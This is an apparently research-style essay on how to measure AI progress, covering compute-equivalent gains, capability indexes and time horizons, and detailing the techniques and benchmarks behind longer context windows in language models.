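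*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* notes that a score of zero also seldom implies complete inability. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model must get every one right. A model that succeeds at 70% of individual steps finishes the task 0.08% of the time, so it would probably score zero on a test of a hundred such tasks. At 80% it finishes about 1% of the time, at 90% about 12%, and at 95% about 36%. Someone who tested only the smaller models might conclude that scale does not help, even though it was raising the success rate on each step.

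Byrnes replied to the commenter that he had not meant to play these advances down, but he doesn't think they explain the two published rates he disputes. As he understands it, the rate from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues is based on how well models predict text, which post-training is not meant to improve. The commenter accepted that Amodei, too, discusses reinforcement learning separately from his yearly rate, as a change of paradigm. The commenter also wrote that reasoning training made advanced mathematics and autonomous tool use possible, both of which had been far out of reach for GPT-3 and GPT-4. One can hold both views only by treating "far out of reach" as a very large C'.

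Davidson met a similar difficulty in forecasting. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates how fast AI might improve if AI systems took over AI research. It counts fine-tuning and scaffolding as software, along with algorithms and data. It measures progress in effective compute and puts past growth at about 10-fold a year. At that rate, fitting 30 years of progress into one year would take an efficiency gain of 30 orders of magnitude. Davidson considers this less likely than a new paradigm that enables huge progress "without significant increases in effective compute".

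One reader objected that this was contradictory, because any rise in capabilities is by definition a rise in effective compute, even if the rise is infinite because no amount of compute in the old paradigm would be enough. Davidson answered that the size of the rise depends on which paradigm one measures from. He imagined a new paradigm in which each doubling of compute improves capabilities as much as a thousandfold increase does today. Four doublings, or a 16-fold increase, would then improve capabilities as much as a 10<sup>12</sup>-fold increase would today. But efficiency might hardly have changed when measured within the new paradigm.

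This answer explains why two people can give very different figures for the same system. It does not cover cases where the efficiency gain would be infinite, because it assumes that the old paradigm would eventually reach the same capability.

### A test for sorting an advance

Much of this disagreement goes away once the comparison is specific. One has to choose a task and the score that counts as success, and state exactly what the old method includes, such as its tools, prompts and context window length. The remaining empirical question is whether the old method gets better at this task as training compute grows.

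If a model without the advance can reach the target score with a feasible amount of compute, the advance is an efficiency gain on that task. If that model's score stays flat over a wide range of compute, even with a measure that gives partial credit, the advance adds a capability.

Between these cases, the score rises with compute but reaches the target only far beyond any existing training run. Whether the advance counts as an efficiency gain then depends on the date. A C' of 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP is about ten thousand times the size of the largest runs of early 2026. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, developers would reach it in about six years. A C' of 10<sup>44</sup> FLOP is out of reach on any realistic schedule.

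Whether a technique can be expressed as an efficiency gain can depend on which old method it is compared with, as the train ticket example shows. The browser scaffold adds a capability to a model that could otherwise only write text. But the fair baseline for the training on browsing tasks is a model in the same scaffold without that training. That model might buy the right ticket occasionally, and more often as it gets larger, in which case the training has a finite CEG.

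| Advance | Task | Old method | Old method's score as compute grows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LATS scaffold | short programming problems | model without a scaffold | rises | efficiency gain, CEG above 10 |
| Browser scaffold | buying a train ticket | model that only writes text | stays at 0% | new capability |
| Training on browsing tasks | buying a train ticket | untrained model in the same scaffold | probably rises from a low level | depends on how large C' is |
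| Longer context window | summarising a short article | model with a short window | rises | little or no gain |
| Longer context window | finding a fault that involves many files | model with a short window that reads a few files at a time and keeps notes | may rise | depends on how well the notes work |

Only the LATS row has a measured CEG; the others are worked examples.

On this test, the commenter is right about most improvements on ordinary benchmarks, where base models already score above zero and do better with scale. Davidson and colleagues are right about tasks that need a connection to the outside world. Calling this connection an infinite efficiency gain is consistent but not very useful. A developer who lacks a technique with a CEG of 4 can train with four times as much compute instead, but no amount of extra compute can replace the browser.

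### Other ways to measure such advances

Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two agents. Researchers could run models of several sizes in an old scaffold and a new one, then calculate how much more training compute models in the old scaffold would need to match the results in the new one. Both agents can act, so researchers can plot each one's performance against training compute. The calculation would measure how fast agents improve, but not the first step from no agent to an agent.

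The survey roughly estimates how much training compute a better scaffold is worth. On HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several sources, the ReAct scaffold scored 32 and the later LATS scaffold scored 71. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 15 points with roughly 10 times the training compute, so the 39-point difference between the scaffolds would be worth about 400 times the compute (10<sup>39/15</sup>). Davidson and colleagues call this very uncertain, because the relationship between compute and score comes from only two models. Those models also answered directly, without a scaffold, so the relationship could be quite different for agents, but in 2023 there was too little data for a better estimate.

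A capability index avoids choosing an old method at all. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks on the assumption that

score = σ(α · (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve, the logistic function, and α is how sharply a benchmark separates stronger from weaker models. If α is 1, a model that scores 27% is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty and a model that scores 88% is two units above it, so they are three units apart. The curve approaches 0% without touching it, so a model that fails every task could be any distance below the benchmark. Its place on the scale has to come from other tests. If few of the benchmarks involve browsing, learning to browse will barely move the index.

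The size of a unit is also partly a convention. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that other S-shaped curves can fit the scores just as well but would space the models differently. Benchmark designers also tend to choose tasks that separate the current models, so a steady rise in the index may partly reflect those choices. The essay makes a similar point about ratings based on wins. A model that beats another in 99.9% of coding contests has odds of about 1,000 to 1, but that does not make it a thousand times better at coding.

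Time horizons suit agents better because they are measured in human working time, a unit that exists outside the tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the figure for programming tasks rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. An agent can have a time horizon even if no earlier system could attempt its tasks.

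But equal amounts of time need not be equal amounts of progress. Measured in hours, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than all earlier progress combined. It was much more ordinary on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts the same. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses the logarithm because progress then follows roughly a straight line, which makes changes in the trend easier to find. But this does not show that going from one minute to two is as much of an improvement as going from six hours to twelve.

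An index or a time horizon also measures a finished system with all its techniques combined. To isolate one technique, researchers would have to test the same model with and without it. They might find that a new scaffold lengthens the time horizon from 10 minutes to 40. A forecaster could not multiply this factor of 4 by the growth in training compute, because it is a ratio of task lengths. To convert it, the forecaster would have to know how much more training compute a model in the old scaffold would need to reach 40 minutes, if it could do so at all.

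## How context windows were made longer

Meta's first LLaMA models, from 2023, could take in about 2,000 tokens at once, or three to four pages of text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that can take in a million. Both are transformers, and attention is the main limit on the length of a transformer's input. With a longer input, attention needs more computation and memory, and it has to handle positions that did not occur in training. Most methods deal with only one of these obstacles, so developers had to combine several.

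### How attention works

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer updates that vector in turn. Most of a layer's weights process each token separately. Attention, the part that moves information between tokens, consists of several units called heads, which work in parallel.

Each head multiplies a token's vector by three sets of learned weights to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update token m, the head takes its query and computes the dot product with the key of every token up to that point (it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results). A high score means that the other token is relevant. The head converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, then uses the weights to average the values. In the notation of *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026):

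a<sub>m,n</sub> = exp(q<sub>m</sub> · k<sub>n</sub> / √d) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(q<sub>m</sub> · k<sub>j</sub> / √d)

o<sub>m</sub> = Σ<sub>n</sub> a<sub>m,n</sub> v<sub>n</sub>

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and o<sub>m</sub> is the head's output for token m. If a head compares a token with three others and the scores after dividing by √d are 2, 0 and −1, the weights are about 84%, 11% and 4%, so the output is mostly the first token's value vector.

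### Computation that grows with length

Take a model with 70 billion weights, 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, which is roughly the shape of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. To process one token, it uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, or 140 billion FLOP in total. This part costs the same for the tenth token as for the ten-thousandth. Attention comes on top. In each layer, comparing a token's queries with the keys of n earlier tokens takes about 2 · n · 8,192 FLOP across all heads, and averaging the values takes the same again. Attention therefore costs as much as the rest of the model when

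4 · 80 · n · 8,192 = 2 · 70 × 10<sup>9</sup>

which gives an n of about 53,000 tokens. After 4,096 tokens, attention adds only 8% to the cost of the next one. After 1,048,576 tokens, it costs about 20 times as much as everything else in the model.

When the model reads a whole document, the average token has half the document before it, so attention uses as much compute as the rest of the model when the document is about 107,000 tokens long. Doubling the length quadruples the total compute for attention, which is why people call it quadratic and write it as O(L²), where L is the length.

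Besides requiring many operations, attention over long contexts required moving a lot of data. Standard implementations wrote the score for every pair of tokens to the chip's main memory and then read it back. For 131,072 tokens, one head's scores fill a table of 17 billion entries, or 34 GB at 2 bytes each. The chip spent much of its time moving these numbers instead of calculating, which explains the nearly idle chips that Byrnes describes.

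*FlashAttention* (2022) avoids storing the full table, so the memory it needs grows only in proportion to the length of the input, as *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) explains. The method splits the queries, keys and values into blocks small enough to fit in a much faster memory on the chip itself. It then computes the output block by block, correcting the weights as it goes so that they still add up to 1. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as with the full table.

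The number of operations still grows quadratically with context length. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports that the method runs 2 to 3 times as fast as standard implementations, because memory access had limited their speed.

### Attending to fewer tokens

Reducing the number of operations requires each token to attend to fewer others. The simplest way is a sliding window, in which a token attends only to a fixed number of the most recent tokens, such as the last 4,096. Once the input is longer than the window, the compute per token stops growing. Information from further back can still reach a token indirectly, because each layer can carry it forward by up to one window. In practice it travels a much shorter distance, according to earlier work cited in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

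Linear attention keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it with each new token, instead of comparing pairs of tokens. The compute per token is then constant, but the summary has to hold everything the model may use later.

*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, compares both methods with full attention. The developers replaced full attention in half of the 40 layers of a smaller model, GLM-9B. They trained each version on another 190 billion tokens and tested it with RULER, a set of artificial tasks such as finding facts planted in a long text.

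| Version of GLM-9B | RULER at 64K tokens | RULER at 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | 85.4 | 75.3 |
| Sliding window in every second layer | 65.9 | 44.9 |
| Sliding window in layers chosen by a search | 83.7 | 69.6 |
| Linear attention (Gated DeltaNet) | 76.8 | 64.0 |
| Simplified linear attention that reuses the old weights | 81.8 | 67.0 |

Before the extra training, the version with a window in every second layer scored only 6.5 at 128K. The choice of layers matters a great deal, since some seem to do most of the retrieval of distant information. The losses also depend on the test. On a test of learning from many examples in the context, the simplified linear version beat full attention by 4.5 points at 128K. All of these versions keep full attention in half of their layers, so on very long inputs they save at most about half of the compute that full attention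 uses.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a form of sparse attention that selects tokens by content instead of distance. A small added component, the indexer, gives every earlier token a rough relevance score. The indexer takes little compute because it has few heads and can work with 8-bit numbers. The main attention then uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, or one in 64 for an input of 131,072 tokens.

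DeepSeek added the indexer to an existing model. It first froze the model's other parameters and trained the indexer on 2.1 billion tokens to reproduce the attention weights that full attention gave to each token. It then turned on token selection and trained the whole model on 943.7 billion tokens. Zhipu used the same method for GLM-5 and found that 20 billion tokens were enough for the second stage.

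The main attention's computation falls from O(L²) to O(L · 2,048), a 64-fold reduction at 128K tokens. *GLM-5* reports that attention computation as a whole falls by a factor of only 1.5 to 2 on long inputs, which roughly halves the GPU cost at 128K tokens. The indexer still has to score every earlier token, so its own computation remains quadratic, though much lower. This is presumably why the measured saving is so much smaller than 64-fold.

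The sparse version of GLM-5 matched or beat the dense version on three long-context tests but did worse on a fourth, HotpotQA (63.0 versus 66.3). On a smaller model, training only the indexer reduced the RULER score at 128K from 79.2 to 71.4, and training the whole model on another 150 billion tokens recovered almost all of the loss. The report calls the method "lossless by construction", which seems too strong, because the main attention skips any token that the indexer ranks too low. Whether anything is lost therefore depends on how well the indexer ranks tokens.

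DeepSeek also found no substantial loss, and its sparse model scored four points higher than its predecessor on an independent long-context test. However, the sparse model had trained on almost a trillion more tokens, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of sparse attention.

DeepSeek-V4's developers shortened the sequence itself. About half of the layers merge every 4 tokens into one entry and then select the most relevant entries, up to 1,024 in the larger version of the model. The others merge every 128 tokens into one entry and attend to all the entries, only about 8,000 for a million-token input. Every layer also has a sliding window of the last 128 tokens, because merged entries blur the details of recent text. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that, with a million tokens of context, the larger version needs 27% as many operations for each new token as DeepSeek-V3.2.

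In the newest model in the series, from September 2026, some layers reuse the selections of earlier ones. In the second half of the network, the first indexer still scores the whole input, but it also lists candidates, for example 16,384 positions, and later indexers search only that list. When the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million, the computation needed for the next token rises by only a quarter, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. In the 70-billion-weight example with full attention, it would rise about 19-fold. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because DeepSeek counts an operation on 8-bit numbers as half an operation and one on 4-bit numbers as a quarter.

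Reducing the compute used by the search itself can lower accuracy. *Latent Sparse Attention* (2026) tests several designs on inputs of up to 10 million tokens. At 10 million tokens, a version that uses tree search scored between 55 and 60 on three RULER tasks where ordinary sparse attention scored 100.

### Memory for keys and values

To write each new token, a model needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones. These don't change, because a token attends only to itself and what came before it. The model therefore stores them in the KV cache instead of computing them again at every step. For each token, the cache takes up

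2 · layers · key-value heads · head dimension · bytes per number

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Suppose the 70-billion-weight model has 8 key-value heads of dimension 128 and stores each number in 2 bytes. The cache then takes 2 · 80 · 8 · 128 · 2 = 327,680 bytes per token, or about 0.33 MB. This matches the 327 KB that *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) lists for Qwen-2.5 72B, a model of similar size. At 131,072 tokens, the cache takes up about 43 GB.

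The original transformer gives each query head its own keys and values. With this design, the model in the example, which has 64 query heads, would need a cache eight times as large, at 2.6 MB per token or 344 GB for the whole context. The weights take up only 140 GB at 2 bytes each. All users can share one copy of the weights, but each conversation normally needs its own cache, and the chips read that cache again for every token they generate. A large cache therefore limits how many people a company can serve at once, even when a single long conversation would fit in memory.

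In multi-query attention, all the query heads share one set of keys and values. Grouped-query attention is a compromise in which each group of query heads shares one set. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, has 64 query heads and 8 key-value heads, according to *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025).

*GQA* (2023) explains how developers can convert an existing model to multi-query attention. They average the weights that produce the keys and values across heads, then pre-train the model further for a small fraction of the original steps. Sharing keys and values lowers the model's quality, which *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) attributes to the loss of weights. Sharing also doesn't reduce the computation needed for attention scores, because every query head still compares its own query with every key.

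Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek uses, compresses the keys and values of all heads into one short vector. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model multiplies a token's vector by a learned matrix to get the short vector, then stores it with a small key that encodes the token's position. Other learned matrices can expand the short vector into separate keys and values for each head. DeepSeek-V3 stores 576 numbers per token in each layer. With 61 layers and 2 bytes per number, that is 70 KB per token, less than a quarter of the 327 KB in the example, even though DeepSeek-V3 is a much larger model.

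Latent attention saves memory but can increase computation. According to *GLM-5*, when the model generates text, each head computes dot products of 576 numbers, compared with 128 in grouped-query attention. In Zhipu's experiments, latent attention also did worse at first, scoring 33.5 on a programming test where grouped-query attention scored 38.5. The developers raised the score to 36.7 by changing how the optimiser updates each head's weights. How well an attention design performs therefore depends partly on the training method, which makes it hard to compare designs fairly.

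*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* sorts the ways to shrink the cache into three kinds, and their savings multiply when combined. A developer can make each entry smaller (as grouped-query and latent attention do), merge several tokens into one entry, or let several layers share the same entries. The model uses all three and stores most of its numbers in about 4 bits each. Its main cache takes up only 890 bytes per token.

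| Design | Cache per token | Cache at 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-weight example, 64 key-value heads | 2.6 MB | 344 GB |
| The same with 8 key-value heads | 0.33 MB | 43 GB |
| The same with 1 key-value head | 41 KB | 5.4 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3, latent attention | 70 KB | 9.2 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 bytes | 0.12 GB |

The last row leaves out the keys and values of the sliding windows, which take up a fixed amount of memory on long inputs.

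### Positions the model has never seen

Attention as described so far ignores word order, because the dot product of a query and a key is the same wherever the two tokens appear. Most current models add order with rotary position encoding (RoPE). It groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. The tokens' positions then affect the dot product only through the difference between the two angles, which depends on how far apart the tokens are.

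The pairs rotate at different speeds. In the first LLaMA models, which use heads of dimension 128, the fastest of the 64 pairs completes a full turn about every 6 tokens, and the slowest about every 54,000. The fast pairs help distinguish neighbouring tokens, and the slow ones indicate a token's rough position in the text.

LLaMA was trained on texts of at most 2,048 tokens. Over that distance the slowest pair turns only 14 degrees, so the model never learned to handle larger angles from that pair. Over 8,192 tokens, the pair turns 54 degrees.

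Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, found that a model given text longer than it was trained on fails to use even nearby text. A model trained on 2,048 tokens could not answer a question at position 3,000 even when the answer was at position 2,900. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, rose from about 7 to more than 1,000, as bad as that of an untrained model.

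They explain this by treating the attention score as a sum of waves, one for each pair. Training limits the size of the sum only at distances up to 2,048 tokens. When they fitted such a curve to random points between −1 and 1, it stayed small inside the trained range but exceeded 8,000 outside it.

Training on longer texts alone extends the context window slowly. After more than 10,000 training steps, the length that the model could effectively use had grown only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens. Chen and colleagues therefore rescaled the positions, dividing each by 4 to extend the window from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens. Position 8,000 becomes 2,000, and neighbouring tokens are a quarter of a step apart. All the angles then lie within the range covered in the model's original training.

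Position interpolation reduced perplexity at 8,192 tokens from more than 1,000 to below 20 without further training. After 1,000 training steps, perplexity fell to 6.95, slightly better than the original model's 7.20 at 2,048 tokens. A version extended to 32,768 tokens reached 6.77 at full length but was slightly worse than the original on short texts.

Dividing every position by the same number makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart. The fastest pair normally turns 57 degrees from one token to the next, but after a 16-fold extension it turns less than 4. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) states that models extended this way begin to degrade beyond about 8-fold. Chen and colleagues still saw perplexity improve at 16-fold, so the limit probably depends on the model and the test.

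YaRN rescales each pair according to its speed. For a model trained on 4,096 tokens, such as Llama 2, it works like this:

- Pairs that complete more than 32 turns within the trained length stay as they are. These have a full turn of less than 128 tokens.
- Pairs that complete less than one turn slow down by the full factor, because longer distances would otherwise produce angles that the model has never seen.
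- Pairs in between slow down by a smaller factor.

YaRN also multiplies the attention scores by a constant, about 1.6 for a 16-fold extension, so that attention concentrates more on the highest-scoring tokens.

Developers can also slow the rotation by raising the base, the constant that sets all the speeds. This hardly affects the fastest pairs but greatly slows the others. The first LLaMA models used a base of 10,000. Llama 3.1 uses 500,000, so its slowest pair takes about 2.6 million tokens to complete a turn, up from 54,000.

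### Training on long inputs

After rescaling, a model needs only a little more training. Neither of the 2023 papers directly reports the total number of tokens used, so the first four figures below are the number of steps multiplied by the sequences per step and the tokens per sequence.

| Model and method | Context window | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, position interpolation | 2,048 to 8,192 | 0.5 billion tokens |
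| LLaMA 7B, position interpolation | 2,048 to 32,768 | 4.2 billion tokens |
| Llama 2, YaRN | 4,096 to 65,536 | 1.7 billion tokens |
| Llama 2, YaRN | 4,096 to 131,072 | 2.5 billion tokens |
| Llama 3 405B | 8K to 128K | about 800 billion tokens |

Peng and colleagues report that their training used less than about 0.1% as much data as the original pre-training. Their model with the 131,072-token window was trained on texts no longer than about 65,000 tokens, but they report that it could predict text at twice that length.

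Llama 3 used 800 billion tokens to lengthen its context window, about 300 times as many as the larger YaRN run. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta did this in six stages and moved on only when the model had recovered its scores on short texts and could find a sentence planted anywhere in the longer ones. Small runs like YaRN's are good evidence that a model can adapt quickly to new positions. However, most of their results are perplexity scores, and a model can predict the next word well without being able to use the whole of a long document. Because Meta was training a model for release, its token count is not an estimate of the minimum needed.

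Developers usually leave long texts until the end of training because the compute needed for full attention grows with the square of the text's length. In the 70-billion-weight example with full attention, a training token takes about twice as much compute in a text of 131,072 tokens as in one of 8,192, and about ten times as much in a text of a million. DeepSeek-V4's training began with texts of 4K tokens, then moved to 16K, 64K and finally a million. The order matters less when attention takes less compute. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash trained with sparse attention from the start, on sequences of 64K tokens.

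Training also takes more memory than running a model, because the chips have to keep intermediate results for every token until they have updated the weights. A long text may not fit on one chip even with FlashAttention. *Ring Attention with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context* (2023) introduced a method that splits the text into pieces and gives one to each chip. The chips pass their keys and values around a ring, so every piece can attend to the others without any chip holding the whole text. The maximum length grows with the number of chips, and the method allowed training on sequences of more than 30 million tokens on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. The method does not reduce the total number of operations.

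DeepSeek needed a variant of this for its compressed attention, because a group of tokens to be merged into one entry can be split between two chips. Before merging, each chip sends its last few entries to the next chip.

### Which methods save compute and which allow new lengths

A more efficient form of attention saves more compute on longer inputs. In the 70-billion-weight example, attention adds about 4% to the compute needed for training on texts of 4,096 tokens. Even a method that eliminated this extra compute would give a compute-equivalent gain of only 1.04 at that length, if the model stayed equally good. With texts of a million tokens, the same method would give a gain of about 11. Efficiency studies that train small models on short texts will show almost no gain from such a method.

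| Method | At a length that already worked | At longer lengths |
|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | same FLOP, 2 to 3 times the speed | removes the quadratic need for memory |
| Sliding-window and linear attention | fewer operations, often less accurate | cost grows more slowly |
| DeepSeek's sparse attention | about half the GPU cost at 128K | makes a million tokens affordable when combined with compression |
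| Grouped-query and multi-query attention | little change in FLOP, more users per chip | a longer cache fits in memory |
| Multi-head latent attention | more operations per generated token, less memory | a longer cache fits in memory |
| Position interpolation and YaRN | no saving | the model works where it used to fail |
| Splitting a text across chips | no saving | training on texts too long for one chip |

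Position rescaling is the clearest case of a method that adds a capability. More training on texts of 2,048 tokens would not have helped LLaMA with position 8,000, because those texts contain no such position. But if the old method includes pre-training a new model on long texts, position interpolation achieves the same result with far less compute.

Methods that reduce computation or memory effectively add a capability when they make longer context windows affordable. A developer could hold a 344 GB cache by spreading it over enough chips, but few users would pay for them. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that could take in 10 million tokens but chose not to release it because of the cost.

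DeepSeek's comparison at a million tokens has a similar complication. The 27% figure represents an efficiency gain of almost 4-fold over DeepSeek-V3.2, but DeepSeek had trained that model on sequences of only 128K tokens. The gain is therefore relative to an estimate of the compute the older design would have needed at a length it was never trained for.

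## How much of a long context models can use, and what it lets them do

A model can accept a long input without being able to use all of it. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, has a context window of 10 million tokens, but Epoch AI estimated from two reading tests that its accuracy fell below 80% after fewer than 500 tokens.

### The growth of context windows

Epoch AI collected the context windows of 123 models and fitted a trend to those that were among the ten longest at release. The longest windows grew about 30-fold a year from mid-2023 to June 2025, when the data end, with a 90% interval from 10-fold to 50-fold.

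| Date | Model | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4,000 |
| June 2023 | GPT-4, larger version | 32,000 |
| July 2023 | Claude 2 | 100,000 |
| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 | 200,000 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 million |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 10 million |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 1.05 million |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 million |
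| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1 million |
| December 2026 | SubQ Savant | 4 million |

Context windows did not keep growing 30-fold a year. As of November 2026, the leading developers offer about a million tokens, whereas growth at that rate from Gemini 1.5 Pro's 2 million would have brought the longest window to about 10 billion. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a million for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window* gives the same figure for Google's model.

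The longer context windows of late 2026 come from smaller companies. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) announces a window of 4 million tokens, and Mirendil (2026) says its coding model Fern has one of up to 10 million.

AINews' *Context Drought* attributes the plateau to a worldwide shortage of memory chips. This explanation fits an ordinary design, whose KV cache would take up about 330 GB for a million tokens in the 70-billion-weight example. But at DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's 890 bytes per token, 10 million tokens would take up only about 9 GB. If other developers have compressed their caches as much, something else must be limiting context windows, perhaps the compute needed to read the input or a lack of customers who would pay for it.

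Long prompts became cheaper relative to short ones, at least at Anthropic. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Claude Sonnet 4 cost twice as much per input token for prompts above 200,000 tokens when its million-token window launched in August 2025. By March 2026, Anthropic charged the same rate for prompts of any length on its newer models. OpenAI still doubles the input price of GPT-6 Astra for prompts above 272,000 tokens.

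### What the tests demand

A model's usable context length is the longest input on which it still performs a stated task at a stated accuracy. This length varies between tasks, often greatly, so what a test requires of the model matters as much as the score.

The easiest common test is the needle in a haystack, in which a tester hides one sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks the model about it. *Context rot* (Lee, 2025) describes how Greg Kamradt tried this in November 2023 with a sentence about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1 both did worse as the text grew, especially when the sentence was near the middle. Models got much better at this test within months.

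Poor prompting caused part of the early failure. Anthropic raised Claude 2.1's score on a similar test from 27% to 98% by starting the model's answer with a phrase that introduced the most relevant sentence.

A harder test, multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR), uses a long conversation in which the user makes several very similar requests. The model must reproduce the reply to one of them, such as the third. In the eight-needle version, it must tell the right reply from seven near-copies, so recognising the topic isn't enough.

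In both tests the question shares words with the answer. NoLiMa, from researchers at Adobe, removes this overlap. The text might say that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To connect the two, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. Lee reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99% on short prompts to 70% at 32,000 tokens, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 88% to 30%. Scores dropped further when the question named the state of Saxony instead of Dresden, which adds another step. All of these models are now old.

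AbsenceBench gives a model a text and a copy with parts removed, and the model must identify what is missing, so there is no needle to find. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning on, scored 95.4% on lists of numbers but only 30.9% on changes to computer code. AbsenceBench suggests that the attention mechanism itself may cause the difficulty, because a gap has no key for a query to match.

GraphWalks requires the model to use information from all over the input. The prompt lists the links in a large network, and the model has to find which points can be reached from a given starting point. A longer list also makes the search harder, so a falling score could come from the length of the input or from the harder search.

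Epoch AI estimated usable context lengths from the two-needle version of MRCR and from Fiction.liveBench, a test of how well models follow a story. For each model and test, it fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of input length and took the length at which the line crossed 80% as the usable length. By this measure, the usable length of the best models rose more than 250-fold in the nine months to June 2025.

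The length of context that models can use is clearly growing, but the rate is uncertain. The underlying fit implies growth of 3,000-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 200-fold to 20,000-fold. Comparing only the best model at each end of the period gives a rise of about 130-fold, from 6,900 tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2024 to 877,000 for a June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The version released a month earlier had reached only 26,000. The 877,000 figure also relies on extrapolation, because Fiction.liveBench stops at 192,000 tokens. On the eight-needle test, the same June model stayed above 80% only at 8,000 tokens.

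### Chroma's study of 18 models

When a model scores lower on longer inputs, the task may have become harder as well as longer. Hong, Troynikov and Huber tried to separate the two effects in *Context Rot* (July 2025). They work at Chroma, which develops retrieval for AI applications, so they had some commercial interest in finding that long contexts fail, but they published their code.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main experiments, they kept the question and needle the same and changed only the amount of surrounding text, which came from essays or research papers. One question was about the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate. The researchers first checked that the surrounding text contained no other answer. They then tested every combination of needle and text at 8 lengths, with the needle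 in 11 positions. The study took 194,480 model calls, and the models refused to attempt only 69 of them.

Every model became less accurate as the input grew. Accuracy fell faster when the needle was less similar to the question, although the stronger models could answer the same questions in short inputs. Adding one distractor, such as the best advice from a college professor, lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further. The Claude models tended to reply that they could not find an answer, while the GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer.

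Two results were less expected. The position of the needle made no notable difference, so the weakness in the middle that Kamradt found in 2023 did not appear. All 18 models also did better when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text. Hong and colleagues do not know why, and they don't offer a mechanism for the overall decline either.

In another experiment, the models only had to copy out a list of 25 to 10,000 words, all the same except one. They made more mistakes on longer lists, and some began producing words that were not in the input. Because the output grew along with the input, the experiment can't show whether the longer input or the longer output caused the errors.

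### Results from 2026

The newest models are far better at finding information in long inputs. The table shows the scores that the developers reported on the second version of MRCR.

| Model | Shorter input | Around 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% at 128K | 26.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% at 256K | 78.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% at 256K | 32.2% |
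| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% at 256K–512K | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% at 256K–512K | 96.3% |

R&D World used Gemini 3 Pro's figures from November 2025 to argue that the gap between advertised and usable lengths was growing. Three months later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 76% at a million tokens, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*; the slightly higher figure in the table comes from AllThings.How. OpenAI's launch announcement of September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's scores for inputs between 512,000 and a million tokens, a somewhat easier test than one at the full million. Even so, the length at which the best model scores above 80% with eight needles rose from 8,000 tokens to at least half a million in about fifteen months.

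Usable length can also shrink from one model to the next. Claude Opus 4.7 has the same window as Opus 4.6 and is better at programming, but its score at a million tokens is less than half of Opus 4.6's.

There are signs of progress beyond retrieval. According to Google, Gemini 4 Neon scores 95.2% on GraphWalks with inputs of 256,000 to a million tokens. Subquadratic reports more mixed results for SubQ Savant, which scores 92.6% on RULER at 4 million tokens but 68% on LongBench V2, a test of understanding and reasoning on inputs of up to 2 million tokens.

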